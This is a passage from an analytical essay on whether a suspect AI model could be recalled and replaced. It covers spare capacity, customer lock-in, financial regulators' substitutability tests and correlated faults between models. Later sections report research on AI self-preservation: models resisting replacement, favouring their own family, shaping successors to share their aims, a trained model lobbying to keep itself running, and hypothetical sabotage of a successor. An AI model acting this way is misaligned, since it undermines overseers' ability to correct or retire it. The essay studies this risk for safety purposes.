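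Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, estimated the effect of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT by comparing the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Their data covered more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

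Many Italians may have gone back to ChatGPT itself, so the recovery may not show that people quickly found a substitute. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, such as Tor, which hides a user's location. Such tools can get around a ban in one country, but they could not restore access to Fable 5 after Anthropic shut it down.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban disrupted some people's work, but the 50% figure is a poor guide to what programmers would lose today, when they rely on AI far more and have many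 more models to choose from.

### What set the pace

The table compares the four withdrawals.

| What people lost | Who decided | Time until it was gone | What they used instead | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth | More than seven months | Mostly models from rival companies | Workflows, agents and staff time |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Hours | Older Claude models, GPT-5.5 and open-weight models | The newest abilities, for 19 days |
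| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | Same day, but OpenAI restored it for subscribers until February 2026 | GPT-5 | A familiar style and companion |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | About a day | Often ChatGPT itself, through tools that bypass blocks | Possibly a few days of some programmers' output |

When developers switched off their own models, it took a day or less. The Pentagon took seven months because it wanted the work to continue, so it kept Claude until something else could do the job. That period therefore measures how long a large and heavily regulated organisation needs to build a replacement, and it is much longer than the few weeks that many companies in VentureBeat's survey reported. It doesn't show how long the Pentagon would have taken to turn Claude off if it had been willing to accept the damage.

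No one suspected any of these models of trying to entrench itself. Human decisions and habits are enough to explain the delays: security rules, a lawsuit, staff who liked the tool they had, and a company that did not want to lose subscribers. A model that tried to make itself harder to remove could add to all of these. But the Pentagon staff who delayed thought the quarrel was political and would soon end. They might have moved much faster if they had seen evidence that Claude was working against them.

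## Could everyone switch at the same time?

When the Pentagon replaced Claude, its new suppliers had months to find computing capacity for one customer. A general recall of a dangerous model would send all of its customers to the same few rivals within days. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 didn't test whether rivals could serve that many customers at once, because many users went back to older Claude models that Anthropic was still running.

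One customer can leave a provider easily because the others stay. Models run on specialised chips, each of which can process a limited number of tokens a second. A rival can usually fit one more customer into the capacity it keeps for busy hours, but if thousands arrive together, it has to slow down its answers, refuse requests or raise its prices. Banks have the same problem, since on an ordinary day they can pay any depositor who withdraws their savings, but they can't pay all of them at once.

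### A worked example

Suppose three providers serve a whole market, and each uses 80% of its capacity. All the figures are invented.

| Provider | Work it carries | Capacity | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 35 | 43.75 | 8.75 |
| C | 25 | 31.25 | 6.25 |

If everyone has to stop using A, 40 units of work are displaced, but B and C have only 8.75 + 6.25 = 15 units of spare capacity. They can absorb 37.5% of the displaced work. The other 25 units must wait until someone adds capacity.

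Now suppose A has 400 customers with 0.1 units of work each. B and C together have room for 150 of them, so any single customer could easily switch. If all 400 leave, 250 find no replacement. Those 250 lose the whole value of the system until capacity grows, even if adapting their prompts would have been easy.

The result depends on A's share of the market (*s*) and the fraction of capacity that its rivals already use (*u*):

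*share of displaced work that rivals can absorb = (1 − s) × (1/u − 1) / s*

| Capacity that rivals already use | Share of A's work they can absorb |
|---|---|
| 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 95% | 8% |

Everyone can move only if the rivals are using no more than 1 − *s* of their capacity, which is 60% when the provider has 40% of the market and 90% when it has 10%. A market leader's model is therefore much harder to recall than a small competitor's. Anthropic was about as large as A by enterprise spending at the end of 2025, although spending is only a rough guide to computing use.

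The example leaves out some complications. A provider that is 80% full on average may have no room at all during its busiest hours. Rivals' models may also need more or less computing for the same work. On the other hand, developers use many of their chips to train new models. In an emergency, they could pause training and use those chips to serve customers, which might free a lot of capacity without new data centres.

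### Who gets the spare capacity

Customers who leave early get whatever spare capacity the rivals have. This gives a suspicious customer a reason to leave before the evidence is conclusive, which strengthens the objection. But the customers who can leave fastest aren't necessarily the ones who most need a replacement. A start-up with a gateway might switch in an afternoon, while a hospital that needs security approval might find no capacity left by the time it can switch. If the rivals raised their prices, an advertising company could also outbid the hospital.

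A shortage could also delay the recall itself. If officials expect a recall to leave hospitals without a working system, they will probably want stronger evidence before ordering one. They might wait for something close to proof, even if each customer is free to leave on a suspicion.

### How scarce capacity was in 2026

Companies' enthusiasm for AI agents led to what Narayanan and Kapur call an "era of token scarcity". They accept that capacity is arguably short today but expect investment and more efficient algorithms to end the shortage. Whether everyone could switch at the same time depends on how much capacity providers already use, and their essay, which is about long-run profits, gives no figures for that.

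Capacity can grow quickly. OpenRouter's traffic more than doubled between March and August 2026, and providers were able to serve it. But OpenRouter is only part of the market, and the providers had five months to adjust, while in a recall they might have a few days.

There might not be enough spare capacity for a recall after the shortage ends either. Narayanan and Kapur argue that competition between near-identical models will push prices down towards the cost of producing each token. A provider with thin margins has little reason to pay for idle chips. Interchangeable models, which make it easy for one customer to leave, may therefore also discourage providers from building the spare capacity that would let everyone leave. Overbuilding would solve this problem at investors' expense. Narayanan and Kapur point out that telecom capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the late-1990s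 boom, and then prices crashed.

### Making room

Removing A's model also frees the machines it ran on, which in the example can do 50 units of work. Another model running on half of them could take the 25 units that B and C have no room for. If people still trust A's other models, A can load one of those. If they distrust A altogether, a rival or the cloud company that owns the machines has to run the replacement.

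An open-weight model would be the easiest to install, provided its licence allows it. Some developers publish a model's parameters but restrict how people may use them, according to *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators. Installing a rival's closed model would require the rival to put its weights, which are its most valuable secret, on machines that a competitor had been using.

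Customers could instead give up some of their work. B and C can together do 75 of the 100 units the market wants, so if the customers of all three providers shared the cuts equally, each would have to drop a quarter of their work. If only A's customers cut back, they would have to drop 62.5% of theirs. Spreading the cuts is much easier on A's customers, but it requires B and C to ration their own customers, who did nothing to cause the shortage.

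Smaller models need less computing for each request. All of A's work would fit into the 15 spare units if the replacement needed no more than 37.5% as much computing as A's models. Plenty of work could probably move to smaller models, since most of the work on OpenRouter already goes to models well below the best. Customers who already use a small model would save less computing, and work that needs a frontier model can't move this way.

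The set-up times below are rough estimates, because nobody seems to have tried any of these measures on the scale of a general recall.

| Measure | Licence or contract | Security | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model on the freed machines | An open-weight licence that permits commercial use, or a deal with a rival developer | Staff wipe and check the machines, and protect the parameters of a closed model | Days if engineers have already run the model on the same kind of chip, otherwise weeks |
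| Dropping low-value work | Contracts that let providers serve essential customers first | Providers need a way to check who is essential | Hours if gateways already label requests by importance, much longer if nobody has agreed on an order |
| Smaller models | An open-weight licence or an account with the provider | Regulated organisations have to approve the new model | Days for simple tasks, weeks or months for complex ones |

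The measures work better together. Suppose A's customers drop a quarter of their 40 units, which leaves 30. They move 15 of those to small models that need a third as much computing, so they need 15 + 5 = 20 units in total. B and C supply 15, and another model running on a tenth of A's machines supplies the other 5. Each step is modest, but someone has to arrange them before the recall.

### When the substitute fails too

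An outage is the closest thing to a natural test of simultaneous switching, because it sends many people looking for a substitute within the same hour. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had problems on the same morning. The technology site TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, or that a wider internet fault might have caused the problems. Such an overload is plausible, but no provider seems to have confirmed one.

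There is better evidence that one fault can disable several services. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude, although the models themselves were working. *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (První zprávy, 2026), an article on a Czech news site, mentions a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 and a Microsoft outage in November as signs of how vulnerable European finance is. It also cites Denis Beau of the French central bank, who says outside suppliers are directly or indirectly involved in 60% of the serious incidents that French firms report to supervisors. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) gives a lower figure, about a third, for the EU as a whole. Both figures cover all technology, not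 just AI.

A company can therefore use models from two developers and still depend on one cloud, as a bank would if it bought both Claude and Gemini through Google Cloud. British regulators' 2024 survey, which the Financial Stability Board summarises, found that three companies provided about three quarters of the cloud services that financial firms used. The top three model developers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022.

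Shared infrastructure matters for a safety recall because the substitute has to keep working after the switch. If a bank removes one model and its replacement goes down a week later, the bank has to either stop work or turn the suspect model back on.

The Financial Stability Board also cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volumes, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices changed when ChatGPT was down. If investors had moved straight to an equivalent model, the outages should have made little difference to markets. But investors may wait out an outage of a few hours, and they had fewer alternatives then.

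### How financial regulators test for substitutes

Financial regulators have the most developed official test of whether customers can replace a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, summarises the four criteria:

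- the effect on the financial system if the supplier suffered a large-scale failure
- the importance of the financial firms that rely on it
- how heavily banking, insurance and securities firms rely on it
- how easily those firms could replace its services

The last criterion has two parts in the law's text, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 31*. Supervisors consider whether firms lack real alternatives, even partial ones, for instance because there are few suppliers or the technology is proprietary. They also consider how hard it would be to move data and work to another supplier, given the cost, the time and any new risks. These parts closely match the objection's claims that other models can do the work and that moving is cheap and quick.

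The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns the criteria into a test with two steps. In the first step, a supplier has to pass several numerical thresholds:

1. It supports critical or important functions at 10% or more of the firms in some category, such as banks or insurers, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets.
2. Systemically important firms, both banks and others, rely on it for such functions.
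3. For at least 10% of the firms in a category, either no other supplier has "the required capacity" or moving would be "highly difficult".

Only suppliers that pass all of these reach the second step, where supervisors judge matters that are harder to measure, including how badly firms would suffer if the service stopped and whether the supplier depends on the same subcontractors as other suppliers.

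The regulation mentions capacity, but its formula could miss the problem in the worked example. The formula counts the firms for which no alternative supplier has enough capacity. If supervisors consider each firm separately, all 400 of A's customers have an alternative, because B and C have room for any one of them. A would then score 0% on capacity, even though a recall would strand 250 customers. A could still pass the threshold if moving were highly difficult for enough firms, and supervisors could then consider the combined damage in the second step. But a supplier whose customers could easily leave one at a time might never reach the second step.

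Regulators have done less to apply such tests to AI. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It found little evidence that authorities were evaluating the substitutability of AI services in depth. It suggests measuring the cost and performance of widely used services, the cost and time of switching, the number of competitors, and the number of firms that use vertically integrated AI systems, in which one company supplies several layers such as the cloud and the model. Spare capacity isn't among these indicators, so a regulator using them could count A's two rivals without learning that they are nearly full.

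The same report treats misaligned AI as a separate weakness and concludes that regulators can't yet identify specific indicators for it. Regulators' tests of suppliers mainly cover operational failure. This matters for capacity planning because a supplier usually recovers from a failure, whereas a model removed as dangerous may never return.

### Whether any AI developer is on the list

The supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. It names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, but no specialist AI developer is on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent on 3 December 2026. At a conference in Paris the day before, officials thought such companies were likely to meet the criteria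 in future but set no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme.

Their absence is weak evidence that banks could replace them. A supplier qualifies for the list only if it supports critical or important functions, and the Financial Stability Board found that financial firms apparently made only limited use of generative AI for such work. So OpenAI could be off the list because banks don't yet rely on it enough, even if it would be hard to replace. Banks may also use its models through another company's software, which makes their reliance harder to see.

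Designation would let supervisors demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. It wouldn't create spare capacity, but supervisors could find out how much there is, which individual customers generally can't.

### What to measure

To check whether it could switch, an organisation can start with how much capacity a second provider has promised in writing for the busiest hour of the day, on a model the organisation has already tested. It should also ask how many other customers have been promised the same capacity. A provider could sell the same reserve to many customers if it expects them never to need it at the same time, but in a recall they would all need it at once.

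The organisation then needs to trace both models down to the cloud, region, network and gateway they run on, because two models with no common supplier are a better fallback than four on the same cloud. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank similarly advises financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions.

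Realistic rehearsals are the best check on both. A bank that moves its work to a second model on a quiet Sunday learns whether its own prompts and harness still work, but almost nothing about a recall, because other customers haven't switched at the same time. Regulators could ask the largest customers of one provider to switch together for a few hours on a working day, then measure how much of their essential work continued and how much service slowed for the rivals' existing customers. If that is too risky, they could collect providers' peak-use figures in confidence and calculate the result. For a model with 40% of the market, they would need to know whether its rivals could take on the essential part of that work before the people who depend on it came to harm.

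## Could a model family or a provider become indispensable instead?

Even if every customer could switch at once, the objection would still depend on its fourth claim, that replacing a model ends its influence. Developers release new models several times a year, so a single version rarely stays in use for long. But a customer who moves from one version of Claude to the next still relies on Claude and on Anthropic. The model family, the provider, or the software and records the provider keeps for the customer may therefore be entrenched instead.

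### Customers upgrade more often than they leave

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* repeats the figure that 11% of teams changed provider in a year. It comes from a survey of 150 technical decision-makers that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) ran from 30 June to 10 July 2025. In the previous year, 66% of respondents had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had changed provider.

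Menlo invests in Anthropic, which the same survey ranked first in the enterprise market, so it benefits if customers seem loyal. It also invests in OpenRouter, which benefits if they seem willing to switch. The sample included start-ups as well as companies with at least 5,000 employees, so "enterprise teams" describes it only loosely.

A model version can lose most of its users within weeks while its provider keeps them. A month after Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of its customers using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%.

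Menlo describes changing provider as relatively easy but increasingly rare, so the survey doesn't show that the other 89% were unable to leave. Although few customers switched, Menlo estimates that OpenAI, then the market leader, fell from 50% of enterprise use at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. As on OpenRouter, a provider in a fast-growing market can lose share while keeping most of its existing work, and a safety recall would have to move that work too.

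### Why developers want to be hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur argue that developers have to make their customers stay to recover their investment. They start with Bertrand competition, an economic model in which rivals sell identical products and compete on price. Suppose two developers can each produce a million tokens for $2, and customers can't tell their models apart. If one charges $10, the other can win every customer by charging $9. The first then has a reason to charge $8, and the cuts continue until both charge about $2. That price covers the cost of running the models but leaves nothing for training them or building data centres.

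In practice, firms usually escape this trap because their products differ or because each has a region to itself. Narayanan and Kapur think selling access to frontier models comes unusually close to the theory. At least three developers have similar models and costs, they all serve the same worldwide market, and public benchmarks let customers compare them.

Narayanan and Kapur cite estimates that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. If developers kept 5% of their revenue as profit, they would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue a year to recover the investment within five years. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's present economic output.

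Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines created enormous value, but most of it went to the businesses that used them. Makers of enterprise software have done far better, with gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because their customers find it hard to leave. Narayanan and Kapur see two ways for AI developers to get similar profits. One is to gain a near-monopoly, which they consider unlikely. The other is to sell products and services built on top of the models, which are harder for customers to leave.

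In the simple Bertrand model, customers can switch providers at no cost. If switching would cost a customer $100,000, the provider can charge nearly $100,000 more than a rival before the customer would save money by leaving. The provider's profit therefore depends on the same switching cost that makes its AI model expensive to remove. This is a problem for the objection, because the more alike AI models become, the more reason their developers have to make switching difficult.

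### From a model to a digital employee

Developers have started to sell more than access to models. ChatGPT and Claude Code are products with their own features, and people form habits around using them. The next step is software that draws on a company's stored knowledge, such as ChatGPT's company knowledge feature. Developers also send engineers to redesign customers' work around AI. The most ambitious products are agents that act as members of staff. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such agent from a major developer.

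They describe several ways in which such products could hold customers. Three of them would raise the cost of removing an AI system:

- **Embedding.** A provider's system accumulates a customer's conversations, documents, custom instructions and working procedures. Another company's model could do the same tasks, but it would start without any of this.
- **Commercial terms.** Multi-year contracts, spending commitments and prepaid credits mean that a customer who leaves may have to pay twice for a while. Microsoft and Google can also include AI in office software that their customers already buy, so a separate assistant looks expensive beside it.
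- **Behaviour.** Staff get used to one provider's tools and lose practice at working without any. Some become attached to a model's personality, as GPT-4o's users did. In writing and other work that depends on judgement, buyers may be unable to tell which model is better, so they stay with the one they trust.

Lost records make switching slower and may leave the replacement permanently worse. Staff who have forgotten how to do a job by hand can't cover for the system while engineers replace it. Contracts probably matter least in an emergency, since a company that fears sabotage is unlikely to keep a model just to use up its credits.

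An agent that works with every team in a company combines embedding and behaviour. It gathers knowledge that nobody has written down, and other people's work comes to depend on it. Narayanan and Kapur warn that it becomes "a digital employee that effectively cannot be fired" unless its makers design it to let customers take that knowledge elsewhere. That would lock the customer in more tightly than the worst enterprise software does.

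The warning is about the employee, though, and the model is only part of the employee. A provider could replace an agent's model overnight without changing the agent's memory, permissions or place in the company. The customer's staff might see the agent as the same colleague after an upgrade. The old model's notes would remain and could go on affecting decisions.

### Doubts about how long lock-in will last

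Narayanan and Kapur themselves doubt that all of this will keep customers for long. The most important records are usually in systems run by established software companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, where AI developers can't easily access them. Developers could instead try to control the software that coordinates agents across those systems. But if open standards keep that software simple and replaceable, power may shift to the customers or to the firms that set up their agents.

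Large customers can also insist on terms that let them leave, and competition authorities can easily spot restrictive contracts. Attempts to build marketplaces around AI products, such as OpenAI's GPT store, have so far created little loyalty. Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist digital employees more than any other product because they create so much dependence.

Their essay is a forecast based on other industries, and it doesn't measure how many AI customers are already stuck with a provider. But it gives good reason to expect switching costs to rise in the products companies rely on most, even if the models inside them remain easy to exchange. They want rules on portability and common standards before that happens, since these are much harder to introduce once customers depend on a provider.

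### How much developers rely on their own models

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own models, and they use them to build the next ones. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that a later stock market filing put the share above 90%. The filing also disclosed that by April, Anthropic's internal use of Claude would, at list prices, have cost more than its payroll.

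Claude also does research at Anthropic. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers the company's own estimate of Claude's share. *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August.

In one example of this research, Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, although the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People still chose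 the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A developer that removed its model might therefore slow the safety research it needed to check the replacement.

OpenAI and Google also rely heavily on AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight-hour day of human work. In June 2026, they were still doing less work than the humans. In September, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have a more independent AI researcher by March 2028. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the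 code.

These figures measure use, which can be high even when a substitute is available. A rival's model might write nearly all the same code. Anthropic also cautions that lines of code exaggerate productivity. Its engineers were adding eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the median estimate among 130 research staff it polled in March was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower.

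Whether people could still do the work themselves is a better clue to how hard it would be to remove a model family or provider. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two comments don't show that staff in general have lost these skills, but they describe the problem that would make a sudden removal hard.

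### Whether a developer could use a rival's model

The best evidence comes from Google, where some researchers have used a competitor's model. Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding* quotes a Bloomberg report that Google, for security reasons, bars most employees from using tools such as Claude Code. Some teams at Google DeepMind, including people working on Gemini, used it with the company's permission. Several DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave when Google considered taking Claude away from everyone to make access equal (Shopifreaks, *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding*, 2026).

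So one frontier developer can use another's model in its most sensitive work. The engineers' reaction suggests that they did not regard Gemini as an equal replacement. Google has since tried to reduce the difference. In a memo quoted by The Decoder, co-founder Sergey Brin required every Gemini engineer to use the company's own agents for complex tasks. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, which three DeepMind engineers blamed on the company's failure to prioritize AI coding. They may have meant that the model wasn't good enough to release, that staff had poor tools to build it with, or both.

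A model trained on a developer's own code is especially hard to replace with another company's model. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* explains that Google needs to train models on its internal code so that they write code it can use. A rival's model would lack that training unless Google shared the code, which is among its most valuable secrets.

Contracts are another obstacle. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing service or train a competing model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access on those grounds in July 2025, after OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code. The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic kept an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI said its use of Claude was industry standard and pointed out that Anthropic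 could still use OpenAI's models.

In June 2026, Anthropic built a similar restriction into Claude Fable 5. According to the model's documentation, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), it would be less effective at work such as designing AI chips or the systems for training large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) explains that users would not have known they were getting weaker help. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, it apologised and made the limits visible, and Fortune (2026) reported that affected requests would go to the older Opus 4.8.

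The restriction affected very few users, but they would include other frontier developers. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was reserving its best model's help with AI research for itself. If OpenAI came to distrust its own model, Fable 5 might be among the best replacements for most of OpenAI's customers but still be unavailable for OpenAI's research. Anthropic could lift the restriction in an emergency, but the two companies would have to agree on this while competing with each other.

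A developer could avoid both the contracts and the secrecy problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers. How much this slowed its research would depend on how much better its own model was. Suppose the developer's model makes its researchers three times as productive as they would be without AI, and the best open-weight model makes them two and a half times as productive. Research that takes six months with the developer's model would then take a little over seven months with the open-weight model, and 18 months with no AI. If the developer had an unreleased model that made researchers five times as productive, switching would turn six months of research into twelve.

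These multiples are invented, but they show why the strongest internal models are the hardest case. Frontier developers are typically a few months apart, so one of them could lose its position after a six-month delay. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that any developer will pull far ahead by using AI to improve AI. If they are wrong, a developer's best model could have no close substitute anywhere, and that model would be doing the work that kept the developer ahead.

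### What would count as survival for an AI

Entrenching its provider may not help a misaligned model, because later versions may not share its aims. Suppose the model writes a company's software in a way that ties the company to the model's provider. If the provider then replaces the model with one that has different aims, the first model has gained nothing, unless it puts some value on its successors whatever their aims.

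That makes it important what a particular AI would treat as its own survival. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 aspen trunks in Utah that are genetically identical and share one root system. Whether someone who fells a trunk has killed a tree or pruned one depends on what counts as the tree. Kulveit argues that much thinking about AI safety borrows its idea of an individual from humans, whose body, mind and motives go together so reliably that nobody needs to ask which of them climbed a mountain. In AI systems, they can separate:

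| What the AI treats as its survival | What a routine upgrade does to it | Whether an entrenched provider helps |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Ends it | No |
| Its parameters | Takes them out of service, though the provider may store them | Only if the provider keeps running them |
| Its model family | Continues it | Yes |
| Its goals | Continues them if the new model shares them | Only if they pass to later versions |

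A model that cared only about its own parameters would conflict with its provider, which wants to sell the next version. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists ways such a model might act, including sabotaging a successor's launch or making the successor look worse than it is. A model that cared about a goal would also have no special reason to favour its provider, since a rival's model with the same goal would pursue it just as well.

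Models can also have a common interest without belonging to the same family. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes running the same model from being trained for a shared reward. Developers could have Claude and GPT take turns on a task and reward them as a single player, which would train each to help the other succeed. Conversely, one model could play several parts with separate rewards, and those rewards wouldn't directly train one part to help another. A customer therefore can't tell from a model's name which other models it would side with.

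### Experiments on replacement and succession

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested how a model's idea of itself affects its response to being replaced. The researchers trained separate versions of each of five open-weight models to identify with one thing, such as the model's parameters or its family. The training answers stated what "I" referred to and what would end it, but contained no preferences and no suggestion that ending was bad.

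The researchers then asked each version to approve its own shutdown and hand its work to another system that could do it equally well:

| What the model identified with | Approved replacement by an identical copy | Approved replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (original models) | 47% | 58% |
| Its running copy | 11% | 5% |
| Its parameters | 74% | 18% |
| Its family | 74% | 28% |
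| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |

The versions that identified with their model family accepted changes to their own parameters, goals and preferences more readily than the original models did, but they were 27 percentage points more likely to reject retiring the whole family. A model like this would cooperate with its developer's upgrades but resist a move to a competitor, which is the kind of move the objection depends on.

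Hao and Ho also let the models decide how to set up a more capable successor. The original models made it follow the human operator in 96% of cases. The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46% of cases, and they trained the successor as their own continuation nearly as often, or more often. An AI could benefit most from entrenching a provider in this situation, because a model that helps build its successor may be able to give it the same aims.

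The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and they had no tools and couldn't act on their choices. The researchers had also deliberately trained the identities into them. Without that training, the models were slightly more willing to give way to an unrelated model than to a copy. The results show that training on 1,200 short question-and-answer exchanges about what a model is could affect whether it accepts a rival as its replacement, but they don't show that any commercial model thinks of itself this way.

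*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as their developers supplied them. Each model chose between keeping an installed system and replacing it with one that scored slightly higher, once in the role of the installed system and once as the proposed replacement. A consistent model would make the same recommendation both times. Thirteen of the models sided with their assigned system both times in more than 40% of cases. As the installed system, they often cited switching costs that they dismissed when they were the replacement.

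In trials that used real models' names and test results, some models favoured their own family. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude's results were better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5.1 also preferred GPT-5.2 to outside competitors and mentioned "ecosystem compatibility". Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, agreed to be replaced by almost any competitor, including some with lower scores.

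Compatibility is a reasonable argument, since staying within a model family often saves work. Gemini may have repeated common business advice or learned to favour Google's products, and Migliarini and colleagues could not tell which. They also told one model, Qwen3-30B, that its replacement was a fine-tuned version of itself. Its bias fell by 9 percentage points without extended reasoning and by 17 with it, but the 17-point drop is uncertain because repeated runs of the unmodified test varied almost as much.

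Either way, a customer who asks a model whether to replace it may get biased advice. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to value its continued operation. In a simulated university help desk, a user repeatedly asked it for a short note about an incident. The model instead recommended that the university keep it running during a change of accounts, citing its accumulated knowledge and the risks of the transition. The bias in such advice is hard to recognise because an honest engineer might say the same thing as a salesperson for the provider.

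### When a provider replaces its own model

The strongest reply on behalf of the objection is that customers who can't leave a provider can still lose a particular model. OpenAI put GPT-5 into ChatGPT in a day. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all its users, it remained their provider and offered them older models. Routine retirements work the same way, and most customers accept them. The provider keeps its contracts and stored records while it retrains or withdraws the model, so customers can be locked in to a provider even if none of its models is indispensable.

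Lock-in could even make a dangerous model easier to withdraw. A provider may hesitate to withdraw its best model if customers can switch to a rival in an afternoon, because they might not come back. If they are tied to its products, it is less likely to lose them. It can also adapt those products to the new model once for everyone, whereas customers moving to a rival would each have to do that work themselves.

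But the decision is then up to the provider. In Mohseni's analysis, customers help keep misaligned AIs in check by leaving, which locked-in customers can't do. If the provider doesn't believe the evidence, or needs the model for its own research, these customers may have to keep using it. They would also have to trust the provider's account of what had gone wrong.

If a fault might affect the whole family, offering another version would not be enough. The provider would have to put an unrelated model, perhaps an open-weight one, into its own products. Customers could keep their records and tools, so this might be the least disruptive way to remove a family that many organisations depend on. But the provider would also have to advertise a competitor's model as safer than its own, which few companies would do unless a government ordered them to.

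## Does the replacement carry the same fault?

Replacing a suspect model makes people safer only if the new model doesn't have the same fault. That is hard to count on, since models are easy to exchange partly because they are alike. Developers train them on much of the same text, with similar methods, to do well on the same tests. If the models also share faults, a rival that takes over the work smoothly may have the same problem.

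Replacing a model protects people from its faults only to the extent that the new model is independent of the old one. Two models are independent with respect to a fault if finding it in one makes it no more likely that the other has it. They can be independent even if they run in the same cloud or on the same chips.

### A worked example

Suppose each provider's model has a 10% chance of a particular fault, and that there are 1,000 pairs of models, each with one model in use and one from a different provider in reserve. These figures are invented.

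| | Faults are independent | Faults have common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the model in use is faulty | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs in which both models are faulty | 10 | 60 |
| Chance that the replacement for a faulty model is faulty too | 10% | 60% |

In both columns, 100 of every 1,000 reserve models are faulty. But when faults have common causes, most of the faulty reserves are paired with faulty models in use, so a reserve is usually faulty when people need it.

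Common causes also raise the level of suspicion that justifies a switch. The insurer stood to lose $1.3 million by removing its model at once and $20 million by keeping a misaligned one, so it had reason to switch when it put the chance of misalignment above 6.5%, assuming the replacement was safe. If the replacement has an independent 10% chance of the same fault, the threshold rises to 16.5%. If common causes give the replacement a 60% chance of the fault when the old model is faulty and about a 4% chance when it isn't, the threshold rises to about 25%.

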